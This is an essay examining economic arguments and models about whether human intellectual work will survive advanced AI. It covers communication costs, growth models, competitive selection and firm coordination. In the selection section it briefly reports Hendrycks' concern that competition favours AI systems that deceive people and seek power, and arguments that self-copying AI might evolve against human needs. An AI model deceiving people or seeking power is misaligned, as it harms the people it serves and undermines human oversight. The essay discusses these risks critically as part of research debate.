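In the company with the designs and reports, a is 24 minutes of machine time, and an hour of that time is worth ten designs. If c is zero, the employee is worth four designs a day, as before. If briefing and checking take the machine 15 minutes a day, the gain falls to 1.5 designs. If they take 30 minutes, the company loses one design a day, even if the employee is unpaid.

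If dealing with people had no cost, a firm would pay at most pa. In a growth model by Restrepo (2025), wages converge to roughly this amount, and comparative advantage may leave people some work, but none that is essential to growth.

The strong form of the claim is that a never exceeds c, for any person or any job. The weaker form is that a sometimes exceeds c, but never by enough to cover s. Expensive compute can preserve human jobs under the weaker form but not the strong one, because briefing people and checking their work uses the same expensive compute that they are supposed to save. The usual answer to complaints about the effort of explaining things is that people will be worth the trouble because AI has such valuable work to do elsewhere, but this can work only against the weaker form.

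Suppose an engineer's day of work saves 200 hours on an AI chip, but dealing with the engineer takes 50. If a chip-hour costs $2, the net saving is $300 a day. An engineer who needs $100 a day to live on can earn a living, with some room to bargain.

Now suppose that a better AI system can do the engineer's work in 20 chip-hours. It also writes clearer briefs and checks replies more efficiently, so c falls to 15, and demand for AI doubles the price of a chip-hour to $4. Hiring the engineer now saves 5 chip-hours a day, worth $20. That is not enough to live on, but someone with a pension or investments might still take the job, since their s could be close to zero. A chip-hour would have to cost $20 for the job to pay $100 a day. If c had fallen only to 25, dealing with the engineer would use more machine time than the work saved, so hiring them would not be worthwhile at any chip-hour price.

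Better AI usually lowers a, because it needs less compute to do what the person does. Whether c falls as fast depends on the kind of improvement. At the writing speed assumed earlier, 37.5 words per second, an AI agent needs about 27 seconds to write a 1,000-word brief, and it can work on something else while the person reads and replies. So the job is worth handing over only if doing it would take the agent longer than writing the brief and checking the result. A chip that runs ten times faster shortens both the job and the brief, but an agent that learns to do the job in a tenth as many steps shortens only the job, because the person still needs 1,000 words to understand it. Over time, gains in skill therefore threaten human work more than gains in speed do, at least for jobs that need a long explanation.

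Checking may be the larger part of c. A computer can check some answers, such as formal mathematical proofs, with far less effort than it takes to find them. But to check a business plan, a machine might have to redo most of the analysis, which would make c nearly as large as a. Poor work can also do damage that later checks can't undo. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* gives the example of surgery, where few patients would choose a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate.

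Better AI sometimes raises *a*. A warning that stops machines from pursuing a mistaken plan saves more compute if the plan would have used a million chip-hours than if it would have used a hundred. But this helps people only if they can still spot mistakes that the machines miss, and better machines should miss fewer.

Better AI could raise or lower p, since it creates more uses for compute but also helps people and machines design and build more of it. Smith and Hendrickson both expect demand to keep compute valuable. Even if they are right, the same demand may raise s by making the energy and land people need to live more expensive.

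## Growth models in which machines can do all work

Whether it pays to hire a person depends on the price of compute, which depends on what the rest of the economy can do with it. Several economists have therefore modelled whole economies in which machines can do every job, or at least every job that can be done from a desk. People keep working in all of these models, but their wages may rise, level off or collapse, depending on a few assumptions about what production needs besides compute and whether machines remain unable to do some tasks.

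### An economy that runs on compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that, in the long run, AGI arrives and makes it possible to do every task with a finite amount of compute, and that total compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo includes even therapy among these tasks, on the grounds that enough compute could make up for the therapist not being human.

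In the model, the amount of any task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the human work that goes into it, Q is the compute, and α is the compute a machine needs to match one unit of human work. The economy's output depends on the amounts of all the tasks, and doubling every amount doubles output.

Restrepo calls a task bottleneck work if it has to expand, or become ever more valuable, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include energy production, logistics, science and decision making. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity while the economy grows, without its price rising excessively. He suggests literature, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics as examples. Intellectual labour includes both kinds, and Restrepo says the boundary between them will depend partly on what people in the future want.

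His main result is that machines end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that people did all the energy engineering and machines did everything else. As compute grew, the machines would produce more and more, while the amount of engineering would stay the same. An extra hour of engineering would become so valuable that it would eventually be worth using compute for it, however inefficient machines were at the job. People could still work as engineers, but alongside machines. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. The theory suggests that people and machines should specialise, but when one trading partner is far larger than the other, the larger one may have to make both goods.

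Supplementary work can remain unautomated because its value does not keep rising. Suppose a machine could do a year of a novelist's work with compute that would otherwise produce $50,000 worth of other things. If there are so many novelists that another year of writing is worth only $30,000 to readers, nobody will use the compute to write novels, and novelists will earn $30,000.

*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in Fortune, presents this part of the argument as a prediction that most jobs are not worth automating. Restrepo says only that much of today's work may never be automated. This protection also limits what people can earn, because a job stays unautomated only while people do it for less than the compute would cost.

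Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output approaches

Y = A(Q + Σ CₛHₛ) + N.

Here Q is the economy's total compute and A is the output from one unit of it. Hₛ is the number of people with skill s who work alongside machines, and Cₛ is the compute needed to replace one of them at their most compute-intensive task. N is the contribution of everyone whose hardest task to automate is one that machines don't do.

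Before AGI, people and compute can multiply each other's productivity, so more compute makes each worker more valuable. In this equation, their contributions are only added together. A person's work is worth the compute it frees for other uses, so the wage is A × Cₛ, or somewhat less for the people in N.

### Paid but not missed

Suppose an economy has 100 people, all working alongside machines, and replacing each person would take 10 units of compute, so that together they are worth 1,000 units of compute. The labour share, the part of total income that pays for human work, is then 1,000/(Q + 1,000). The last column of the table shows how long the machines would take to make up the lost output if everybody stopped working, assuming compute grows by 20 per cent a year.

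| Machine compute | Labour share | Wage, in units of compute | Time to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 10 | 3.8 years |
| 10,000 | 9% | 10 | 6 months |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 2 days |

Each person adds and earns exactly as much in the bottom row as in the top one. So the claim is false in this model if it means that people contribute nothing. But their work makes up very little of the total in the bottom row. Restrepo notes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, and concludes that "In the AGI world, we would not be missed."

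By the figures Restrepo cites, the real economy is a long way from the bottom row. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, an estimate from early 2023. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. The comparison is rough because a machine may need much less compute than a brain to do the same job, in which case the labour share would fall sooner.

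The constant wage also depends on how algorithms improve. If every task came to need half as much compute, wages would not change, because each person would replace half as much compute but each unit of compute would produce twice as much. If only the task that people do came to need half as much, and that task were a small part of the economy, wages would fall by almost half. Restrepo avoids this problem by assuming that the compute needed for each task eventually settles above zero, but it has not settled yet. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a response to Restrepo, cites an estimate that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

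The path to this end state could be smooth or rough. If compute is the constraint throughout, machines first take over the tasks that need the least compute, workers move gradually to harder ones, and total wages rise along the way. If algorithms are the constraint, machines take over each task as soon as someone works out how to automate it. Workers who lose their last protected task then take a sudden pay cut, because they had been paid highly for work nobody else could do.

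### Science done mostly by machines

In the version with scientific research, Restrepo multiplies output by a level of technology, Z, which grows at the rate

Z^(−β) × (scientific work).

The positive number β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge advances. Without AGI, the number of researchers limits progress. Once machines can do some of every kind of scientific work, progress depends on compute instead. If compute grows at rate g, technology eventually grows at g/β and output at g(1 + 1/β). For example, if compute grew at 20 per cent a year and β were 2, technology would grow at 10 per cent and output at 30 per cent.

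Human scientists enter the equation as other workers do, as a fixed amount added to a growing one. Their work saves compute but never produces an idea that machines could not have had. Anyone who believes that people will keep having such ideas rejects Restrepo's first assumption, that every task can be done with a finite amount of compute.

The research version also implies that wages grow as fast as technology. Better technology makes both people and machines more productive, so the wage becomes Z × A × Cₛ. In the example it would rise by 10 per cent a year for as long as compute kept growing, even though the labour share would still fall towards zero and losing people's work would eventually make little difference to output.

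### Why total wages might not fall

Restrepo also argues that total wages will be at least as high with AGI as they were before any machines could do human work. Suppose that a representative 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked there in the old way. They would produce 1 per cent of what the old economy produced, all of which had gone to wages. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding, which in a competitive market equals 1 per cent of total wages with AGI. If the economy already produces as much as it can, the move cannot raise output, so the loss must be at least as large as the gain. Total wages with AGI are therefore at least as high as the old ones.

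Restrepo's argument covers workers as a whole, so some may still lose. It also compares an economy with AGI to one with no compute at all, rather than to today's economy. In the basic model of Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages rise as machines take over some tasks, but once machines can do everything, wages fall back to where they were before any automation. Workers whose wages were near the peak would see them collapse under full automation, even though Restrepo's result would still hold. Thompson and colleagues similarly object that workers might not gain from a move from today's partial automation to full automation.

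The argument also requires people and compute to be the only scarce inputs. Suppose 100 people in a zone without machines could grow 100 tonnes of grain on land that costs 20 tonnes to rent, leaving 80 tonnes for wages. If the owners of AI want the same land for solar panels and bid the rent up to 150 tonnes, it would exceed the whole harvest, and the zone would no longer stop total wages from falling below 80 tonnes.

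Restrepo acknowledges this, but thinks the danger is limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of humanity as a whole, but people who own none of these other factors have only their wages.

### Wages that follow the price of computers

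An older paper by the economist Robin Hanson, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, models what can happen when production needs other things as well. Each computer substitutes for the person who used to do its job and complements the people in all other jobs. As computers get cheaper, they take over jobs one by one, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage.

While computers do only a few jobs, the first effect is stronger and wages rise with the economy. Once they do most jobs, wages fall along with the price of computers. Hanson assumes that this price halves every two years, in which case wages do too. After 20 years, a day's work buys about a thousandth of what it did at the start. Hanson notes that wages could end up below what people need to survive.

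With parameters that Hanson describes as conservative, the economy in his model grows by 4.3 per cent a year before machines can replace people and by 45 per cent afterwards, doubling every 18 months instead of every 16 years. People who own a fixed share of the capital could therefore become much richer while their wages disappeared. The change could also be quick. In one example with fast growth, the share of job types done by machines rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years.

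Wages fall in Hanson's model but not in Restrepo's basic model. Restrepo's economy produces everything from compute and labour, so the millionth unit of compute adds as much output as the thousandth. Hanson's economy also needs factories, roads and other capital that does not get cheaper as quickly as computers do, and doubling all the inputs less than doubles output. The number of machine workers grows much faster than the other inputs they need, which lowers wages in the same way as in Barnett's argument about subsistence.

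Thompson and colleagues doubt Restrepo's version for a similar reason. They point out that some inputs, such as rare earth minerals, cannot readily be made from labour or compute. Over a thousand years of fast growth, Hanson's assumption seems safer than Restrepo's, at least for anything people cannot manufacture.

### Tasks that stay too complex for machines

People's wages can still keep rising in Hanson's model if their advantage over computers is unlimited in the hardest jobs and grows quickly enough from one job to the next. Korinek and Suh work out this possibility in detail. They rank tasks by the compute a machine would need to do them, and assume that machines can do everything below a threshold that rises exponentially. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one does not easily make up for a shortage of another.

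Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automating a task pushes workers into the remaining tasks and lowers their wages, while adding machines makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. In one illustration, where capital is ten times as plentiful as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent by the time machines can do 91 per cent. So wages can collapse while nearly a tenth of tasks still require people.

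If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it and a person earns no more than an equivalent machine. If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people. The outcome then depends on how many very complex tasks there are, which statisticians call the thickness of the distribution's tail. With a thick tail, the share of tasks that machines can't do shrinks slowly enough that investment can keep pace with automation.

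With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages grow by about 2 per cent a year forever if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 per cent a year, and by 18 per cent a year if it shrinks by 9 per cent. If the share shrinks by more than 18 per cent a year, the fastest capital can grow in the long run, wages fall to the return on a machine and stay there. At 1 per cent a year, people would be doing about one in 22,000 of their present tasks after a thousand years, but those tasks would limit the rest of the economy enough to keep people's wages rising.

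Taken literally, the thick tail is hard to believe, because brains are finite and presumably cannot do infinitely complex tasks. Korinek and Suh offer another interpretation, in which society reserves some tasks for people even though machines could do them, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. This is more plausible, but it makes wages depend on people continuing to make that choice. Holding back automation can also reduce output. In a simulation where a government slows automation to make wages grow as fast as possible, the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

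Even a thick tail does not keep wages rising if some other input is in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add a raw material that accounts for 10 per cent of output, wages peak after about ten years. About 15 years later, people earn no more than machines, although there are still tasks that only people can do. Investment fails to keep up with automation because each new machine has less of the raw material to work with.

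Automating research tends to have the opposite effect. In Restrepo's model, compute grows at a rate set outside the model, so growth stays steady. Korinek and Suh let the economy reinvest its output, and find that automating enough research and production makes growth accelerate without limit and raises wages. They expect scarce materials to stop this eventually, but their model does not combine the two effects, so it can't be used to predict where wages would end up.

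Human-only tasks also protect wages less if the economy can grow without them. Thompson and colleagues show that growth might continue indefinitely if machines could do just a set of tasks large enough to support growth by itself. People could then be the only ones able to write good poetry or play professional football and still have little effect on how rich the economy became.

### Too much intelligence for the physical world

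*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), a Brookings working paper by an AI researcher and an economist, assumes that machines can take over all work that people could do remotely, which it calls the intelligence sector. It assumes they can't take over work that requires physical presence, which it calls the physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they take a lot of thought.

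In Kording and Marinescu's main scenario, the intelligence and physical sectors are complements, so total output approaches a limit when only one of them grows. Suppose both sectors start with equal output and the physical sector then stays the same size. With the values they use for illustration, 10 times as much intelligence multiplies total output by 4.4, 100 times as much by 8.7, and 1,000 times as much by 10.5. The limit is about 11.2 times the starting output, however much intelligence is added. They call this intelligence saturation.

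In support, they cite findings that research productivity has fallen by 8 to 10 per cent a year, and that Danish workers who used chatbots saved only about 3 per cent of their time. These findings are good evidence of diminishing returns but weak evidence of a ceiling, because people did most of the research and the chatbots were early ones that could not do whole jobs.

As machines take over intelligence tasks, workers move into the physical sector. If the amount of AI stays the same during this shift, wages rise at first and then fall as more workers compete for physical jobs. If AI doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the shift and then level off, because cheap intelligence makes physical work more productive. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation can be good for workers, but only if AI vastly outperforms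 them. If a machine is barely better than the people it replaces, the economy gains little, but those people still have to find other work.

This result favors workers more than it supports the idea that people will keep doing intellectual work. Once machines can do everything in the intelligence sector, all the people in the model work in the physical sector. An hour of their work in the intelligence sector would still save some compute, but compute is so plentiful by then that they earn more by working with their hands or in person.

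The physical sector preserves work for people only while robots lag behind. Kording and Marinescu report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, whereas the price of a given AI task has recently been halving about every six months. Robot prices are falling slowly by the standards of computing, but quickly on a scale of a thousand years. If robots eventually do the physical work too, the model loses its main difference from Restrepo's.

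The result also changes if the two sectors are substitutes, for example because people will accept virtual travel and live events in place of physical ones. Wages then fall as automation nears completion but can later rise without limit, because more AI keeps adding to output even if the physical sector never grows.

### The missing cost of communication

None of these models includes a cost of communicating with people. In Restrepo's equation for a task, an hour of human work adds to the machines' work, with no compute spent on briefing the person or checking the result. Hanson's model and the one by Korinek and Suh also add the two kinds of work together, allowing for differences in productivity. Kording and Marinescu's model also leaves out the cost of moving workers between its two sectors.

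This makes the models a poor test of the bandwidth argument. In their equations, more human work always raises output, so although the models can show that pay might become very low, they could never show that human work reduces output.

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading the paper as a formal version of the argument about trading with ants. But the paper leaves out communication, which Grace sees as the obstacle to that trade.

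The compute that machines spend on dealing with people would be easy to add. In the case of the 100 people, if machines spent 4 units on each person, the wage would fall from 10 units to 6. If they spent more than 10, no firm would hire anyone, as in the hiring condition. With a million units of machine compute, the labour share would be 0.1 per cent if machines spent nothing on dealing with people, 0.06 per cent if they spent 4 units per person, and zero if they spent more than 10. It would be hard to distinguish these economies using national income figures, although people can contribute something in the first two and nothing in the third. A labour share close to zero is therefore weak evidence that people have nothing to contribute.

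In these models, slow communication with machines could shut people out of the machine economy. The zone without AGI avoids this problem because the people in it never have to communicate with machines. They could go on doing research, writing and planning for one another at their own speed, even if they fitted badly into the rest of the economy. They would still have to compete with the owners of AI for land, energy and equipment, and only a shortage of such resources would stop them from working for each other.

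## Whether competition removes people from AI organisations

The growth models add human and machine work together without accounting for who works with whom. But most intellectual work takes place in organisations, where one slow member can delay the rest. Supporters of the claim argue that competition between organisations would therefore push people out, even if nobody intended it.

### The selection argument

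The argument that competition will remove people from AI organisations is based on evolution. Anything that maintains itself and grows faster than its rivals, whether a species, a firm or a kind of machine part, comes to make up a larger share of the total. If people are slower and less consistent than machines, organisations that rely on people will grow more slowly, and organisations without people will take over.

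Even a small disadvantage matters over a long enough period. Suppose firms that employ people and firms that run entirely on machines each start with half the economy, and grow by 9 and 10 per cent a year respectively. After a century, the firms with people have 29 per cent of the economy. After a thousand years, they have about one part in 9,000. While the economy is growing, a falling share can still mean more work, but once land and energy run out, it means less.

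The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects companies to rely more and more on AI to stay competitive, and those that use it best to dominate the market (*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, 2023). His main worry is that selection will also favour AI systems that deceive people and seek power.

Landry's version of the argument is about the parts of AI systems. *Deconfusing AI and Evolution*, a LessWrong essay whose author calls Landry a mentor, points out that hardware wears out and that learning changes software. It argues that variants that happen to cause more of their own maintenance and copying become more common, even inside what looks like a single AI. Landry and his collaborators expect the surviving parts to be those that create the conditions hardware needs, which are not the conditions people need. They call this "substrate-needs convergence". On this view, people who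 restrain the machines for human benefit would be a burden on them, and the essay compares such people to parasites.

Selection removes people only if they slow an organisation down, and whether they do is in dispute. If taking advice from an experienced chemist raised a firm's growth from 10 to 10.1 per cent, selection would favour firms with chemists. The argument is therefore good evidence that small differences in growth matter in the long run, but not that they will favour organisations without people.

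### Hybrids

Supporters of Landry's argument extend it to combinations of people and machines. They accept that such hybrids may exist for a time, but expect the biological part to hinder the rest, so that versions without it outcompete them. One critic replied that very different parts often go on working together. AI systems, for example, usually run on two kinds of processor, with graphics chips running the model and general-purpose chips running the software around it. Hardware that might replace both exists but has remained rare.

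This shows that a part can stay in use without being good at everything. But the analogy to people is weak, because both kinds of processor are standardised chips that exchange data quickly. Magnetic tape is a closer analogy. Data centres still use it because it stores large amounts of data cheaply, even though finding a file can take a minute or more.

People may also be cheap to employ. A footnote in *Deconfusing AI and Evolution* summarises an argument by Igor Krawczuk that firms will keep human workers because machines need expensive supply chains, firms cannot dismiss machines in a downturn, and people adapt to surprises and look after themselves outside work. Krawczuk also expects firms to use AI to monitor and deskill these workers, so his argument gives firms a reason to keep employing people but gives us little reason to expect those people to do research or planning.

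### Copying, control and the missing rate

Selection needs variation, and critics object that software has little of it, since computers copy code almost perfectly and can check each copy against the original. *Deconfusing AI and Evolution* replies that copying errors are not the main source of variation, because an AI system that keeps learning changes its own code, and the hardware varies too. A computer can correct a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy, but a newly learned behaviour may have no correct version to compare it with.

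This is a reasonable reply about AI that keeps learning. But the essay goes further and argues that no controller could track all the effects of such changes. A controller would not need to do that just to keep people in a job. Checking that a person has approved each new power station, for example, is much easier than predicting everything the power stations will do. Accurate copying gives people no protection when firms compete. Two firms could run identical AI systems and differ only in how many people they employ, and that difference is enough for selection to act on.

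In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that the outcome depends on who selects the AI systems. Dog breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and have bred many for obedience. Companies likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release. Competition can even reward good behaviour, as flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive markets thanks to customers, regulators and, for airlines, the cost of lawsuits. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque, and that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without supervision would be dangerous.

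Their argument is about whether AI will become selfish, so it applies only partly to jobs. An owner can select AI systems for obedience and then use them to replace the staff. Airlines competed on safety because passengers cared about it. The same process would protect human work only if customers, owners or lawmakers cared whether a person did the work.

The selection argument also doesn't establish how quickly selection would act. *Deconfusing AI and Evolution* says that evolution would take "at most hundreds of years" to make people extinct once AI is fully autonomous, but its author admits being unable to calculate the rate. The essay supports the figure by noting that if energy use kept growing, the Earth's surface would be hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years. That is a reason to think energy growth must stop, but it isn't evidence of how quickly selection works. A commenter expected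 superintelligent systems to correct their errors so well that the effect of selection might not be measurable before the sun explodes.

It is hard to choose between these estimates without knowing how much people slow an organisation down. For the two groups of firms, a gap of one percentage point halves the size of the firms with people, relative to their rivals, every 76 years. A gap of a hundredth of a point would take about 7,600 years to do the same.

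The argument also leaves out wages. An organisation that employs people who are less productive than AI systems may still survive if their pay is low enough. Whether it does depends on how far pay can fall and how well people and machines work together.

### Competence and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind model an economy in which firms hire any mix of people and copies of an AI system, and competition leaves only the firms that no rival can profitably replace. The supply of people is fixed, but anyone can run another copy of the AI for the cost of the compute. They present the results as scenarios that follow from their assumptions, not as forecasts.

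The model separates two abilities. Competence is skill at the work itself, such as coding or writing, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination is how well people or AI systems combine their work, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In the main example, a firm with m members produces

L × e^(φm/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

per member. L is the firm's competence, c is its members' average coordination, and φ is 1.75. The second factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The third is the cost of keeping everyone in step, and it reduces output per member as the firm grows if c is below 1. Output per member is highest when the firm has

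m* = φ/(1 − c) − 1

members. L does not appear in this formula, so more competent workers make a firm more productive but do not change its best size.

The example begins with 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both. The coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, and the coordinators have 0.97. Every firm needs both coding and writing, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding and writing scores, 2/(1/coding + 1/writing). This is low if either average is low.

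With coordination of 0.75, the best firm size is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or six. A firm of six coders has a competence of 1.8 and produces 5.0 units per person. A firm of three coders and three writers averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5 and it produces 13.8 units per person. At a price of 0.3 per unit, switching to the mixed firm raises pay from 1.49 to 4.13, although nobody is better at their own job. Pay here is a multiple of the cost of running one copy of the AI. Adding a coordinator to each firm raises the best size to seven. Coordinators earn 2.41, even though they would score lowest on any test of individual skill.

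Human teams can therefore beat an AI that is better than the average person. Working alone, the 14 people have an average competence of 1.69 and none exceeds 1.8, so an AI that scored 3 at both tasks would beat every one of them. But if it coordinated only as well as the average person, it would produce less than 9 units per copy, compared with 13.8 in a balanced human team. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of combining different skills "mosaic intelligence".

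The advantage depends partly on assuming that all AIs have the same strengths. If a company could run one model that excelled at coding and another that excelled at writing, it could combine them as a human firm combines its specialists.

### Four levels of AI

Imas and colleagues then add AI at four levels of ability. Minimal AGI matches or exceeds the average person in competence and coordination, but does not beat the best person at every task. This is a much lower bar than doing all economically valuable work. Supercompetent AI beats everyone at both tasks, but its coordination is no higher than 1. Supercooperative AI has coordination above 1, but does not beat the best people at the tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) beats everyone at both tasks and has coordination above 1.

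Firms can sell in a very large market or in a niche market, where buyers want at most 200 units. Anyone who does not work for a firm gets 0.25 from other sources. The table gives the results for particular AI systems at each level.

| AI available | AI score at each task | AI coordination | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay | People at work, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
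| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | about 13 |
| ASI | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

Nobody loses their job to minimal AGI, but it lowers pay. Anyone can run more copies of the AI, so the price of output falls to the AI's production cost, about 0.20.

With supercompetent AI, coordinators earn more than specialists. The coders and writers form two all-human firms in the niche market, while the coordinators join AI firms in the large one. A coordinator there does only a twelfth as much coding and writing as a copy of the AI. That work is worth 0.08, but improving the coordination of very productive colleagues is worth another 0.39. The AI firms still have about seven members, because the AI has become more competent but no better at coordinating.

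When coordination is above 1, a firm's best size has no limit. In a large firm with coordination of 0.95, doubling the number of members lowers output per member by about 3 per cent. With coordination of 1.05, each doubling raises it by about 4 per cent. One big firm can then undercut two smaller ones, and in a large enough market a single AI firm ends up producing almost all the output. Imas and colleagues note that regulation, competition between AI suppliers and limited capacity would probably prevent this in practice.

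The bandwidth argument is a reason to expect AI coordination to exceed 1. Copies of one model can give each other their entire working state without loss and can share a single objective, whereas people have to summarise what they know and have their own careers to consider. But fast communication is not enough by itself, and teams of AI agents still coordinate poorly in most tests.

### Work outside the AI firms

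At the threshold of superintelligence, both coordinators are out of work, but all twelve specialists still have jobs in two all-human firms, which supply 88 per cent of the niche market. In that market, a copy of the AI produces about 51 units and costs 1 to run. A specialist produces 13.8 units, so a firm can afford to pay a specialist 13.8/51, or 0.27. The specialists keep their jobs because of comparative advantage. They are exactly as productive as they were before AI arrived, but their pay has fallen because the price of their output has fallen.

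The specialists could get 0.25 without working. On these figures, an AI that produced only about 8 per cent more per copy would bring their wage down to that level, and any further improvement would leave them without work. Imas and colleagues say they do not consider what happens to human employment as ASI improves beyond this threshold, so their result is weak evidence about the next thousand years.

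In this model, human work can also reduce output, which the growth models could not represent. A firm of ten ASI copies produces about 664 units. If one human specialist joins, output falls to about 657, because the loss from lower average coordination outweighs what the specialist's work adds. In a firm of 100 copies, the loss is about 76 units. So in this example, a large AI firm gains nothing by employing people, even for free. Competition therefore removes people from AI organisations, but they can still earn a wage in firms of their own.

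The model probably overstates the loss, because it averages coordination over the whole firm. A real firm could ask the specialist for advice once a week and otherwise let the copies work as usual. The model also holds human abilities fixed, but AI tools might help people coordinate better with one another.

### Gradual and sudden job losses

Imas and colleagues show that people could leave work gradually or all at once. In this part of the example, they raise what people can get elsewhere from 0.25 to 1, which equals the cost of running a copy of the AI.

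In the gradual case, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its score on both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. All the specialists who still have jobs work alongside AI in one firm. The firm employs the equivalent of 4.6 specialists at first, 2.4 when the AI scores 3.15, and none when it scores about 3.3.

In the sudden case, the AI's score stays at 4 while its coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches 0.852, when a copy of the AI produces 13.8 units, the same as a specialist in an all-human team, at the same cost. With any further improvement, AI firms undercut the human firms and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once. This happens well before coordination reaches 1, so it doesn't require a giant firm.

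Whether AI replaces people gradually or suddenly depends on whether firms do better by mixing the two. If people and AI are good at different tasks and coordinate about equally well, mixed firms do best and replace people gradually. If their skills are similar but one side coordinates much better, they do best in separate firms, and the human firms survive only until AI firms become cheaper. As AI's coordination improves, an economy can move from the first situation to the second, so a slow initial fall in employment would not be strong evidence that the rest of the fall will be slow. Wages can also be misleading. In another example, coordinators' wages rise at first, because better AI makes firms larger and coordination more valuable, and fall only later.

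Imas and colleagues also derive a condition for people to disappear from firms altogether. It applies to a version with one type of person, in which mixed firms do best and everyone can divide their time between tasks. Firms employ nobody when

R + (c_H − c_M) × ln(1 + m) ≤ w/r.

R is a person's output relative to the AI's on the task where the person compares best. c_H is the coordination of people, c_M is the coordination of AI, m is the best size for an all-AI firm, w is the lowest wage people accept, and r is the cost of running a copy of the AI.

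In the paper's example, the AI is twice as productive as people at every task, so R is 0.5. People will not work for less than 0.6 times the cost of a copy, so no firm would hire them for their task skills alone. But people score 0.95 on coordination. If the AI scores 0.80, this advantage adds about 0.14, for a total of 0.64, and firms employ people. Once the AI's score reaches about 0.88, the advantage adds only 0.10 and firms stop employing people, even though people still coordinate better. If fast communication lets AI overtake people at coordination, the coordination term becomes negative, and it lowers the total further as AI firms grow.

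## Work that depends on human aims, human checking or a human author

Imas, Koh and Legg model firms in which buyers want as much output as they can get for their money and don't care who produces it. Real buyers sometimes care. Parents may want a human teacher, the law may require a human judge, and a designer may only be able to learn what a customer wants from the customer. Such work could survive even if machines became better than people at every task.

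The economist Daniel Susskind has examined what paid work would remain in that situation. Apart from comparative advantage, he thinks some may remain because people prefer that a person does a task or believe that a person morally ought to do it. He distrusts any fixed line between human and machine tasks. Economists used to think that machines could not make medical diagnoses because doctors cannot spell out the rules behind their judgement. Machines then learned to diagnose by finding patterns in thousands of past cases.

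Susskind doesn't think his own two reasons will hold permanently either. Tastes change, and most people would accept a machine doctor if it were enough better than a human one. The moral reason holds up only for people who don't base it on results. Someone who wants human judges because they explain their decisions well, for example, should change their mind once machines explain theirs better.

### Stating what people want

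Saying what you want is labour only if someone else would pay to hear it. A person who orders a new kitchen gives the designer information that no machine had before, but that person is paying for the kitchen and earns no wage for providing the information.

Firms pay for such information, but they don't need much of it. A random sample of 1,000 people shows what share of the public prefers a blue kettle to within about 3 percentage points, and 10,000 people narrow that to 1 point. Another million answers would add almost nothing, so the information can be essential to the kettle maker even though the marginal product of one more person's opinion is close to zero.

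Work that depends on knowing what other people want, such as editing or product design, might pay better. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested whether people have an advantage over AI in this. They asked 296 participants to improve plain black-and-white computer games by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent and playing each version before asking for changes. In the machine-only condition, a language model wrote a single set of instructions for the same agent without playing the game. Participants then stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play a revised game instead of the original. A random draw set the actual price, so they had nothing to gain by understating the amount.

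On average, participants would pay 37 cents for a game designed by a person and 47 cents for one designed by the AI alone. The designers and the buyers were the same people, so a designer could have done well by making something they would enjoy. Another 180 designers, all from creative occupations, also did worse than the AI when 549 new buyers valued their games, though by a smaller margin. Both groups of designers had expected to beat the AI, but changed their minds as soon as they read its idea.

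Buyers rated the AI's games as more creative and more polished. One reason may be that the AI supplied more ideas, since its instructions averaged 235 words, compared with 89 for the professionals and 60 for the amateurs. The experiment didn't test what a person could have added to the AI's design, for example by playing the game and asking for one change, and it covered only a few minutes' work on small games. But it is fairly strong evidence that sharing the customers' tastes is not enough to make someone a better designer than an AI.

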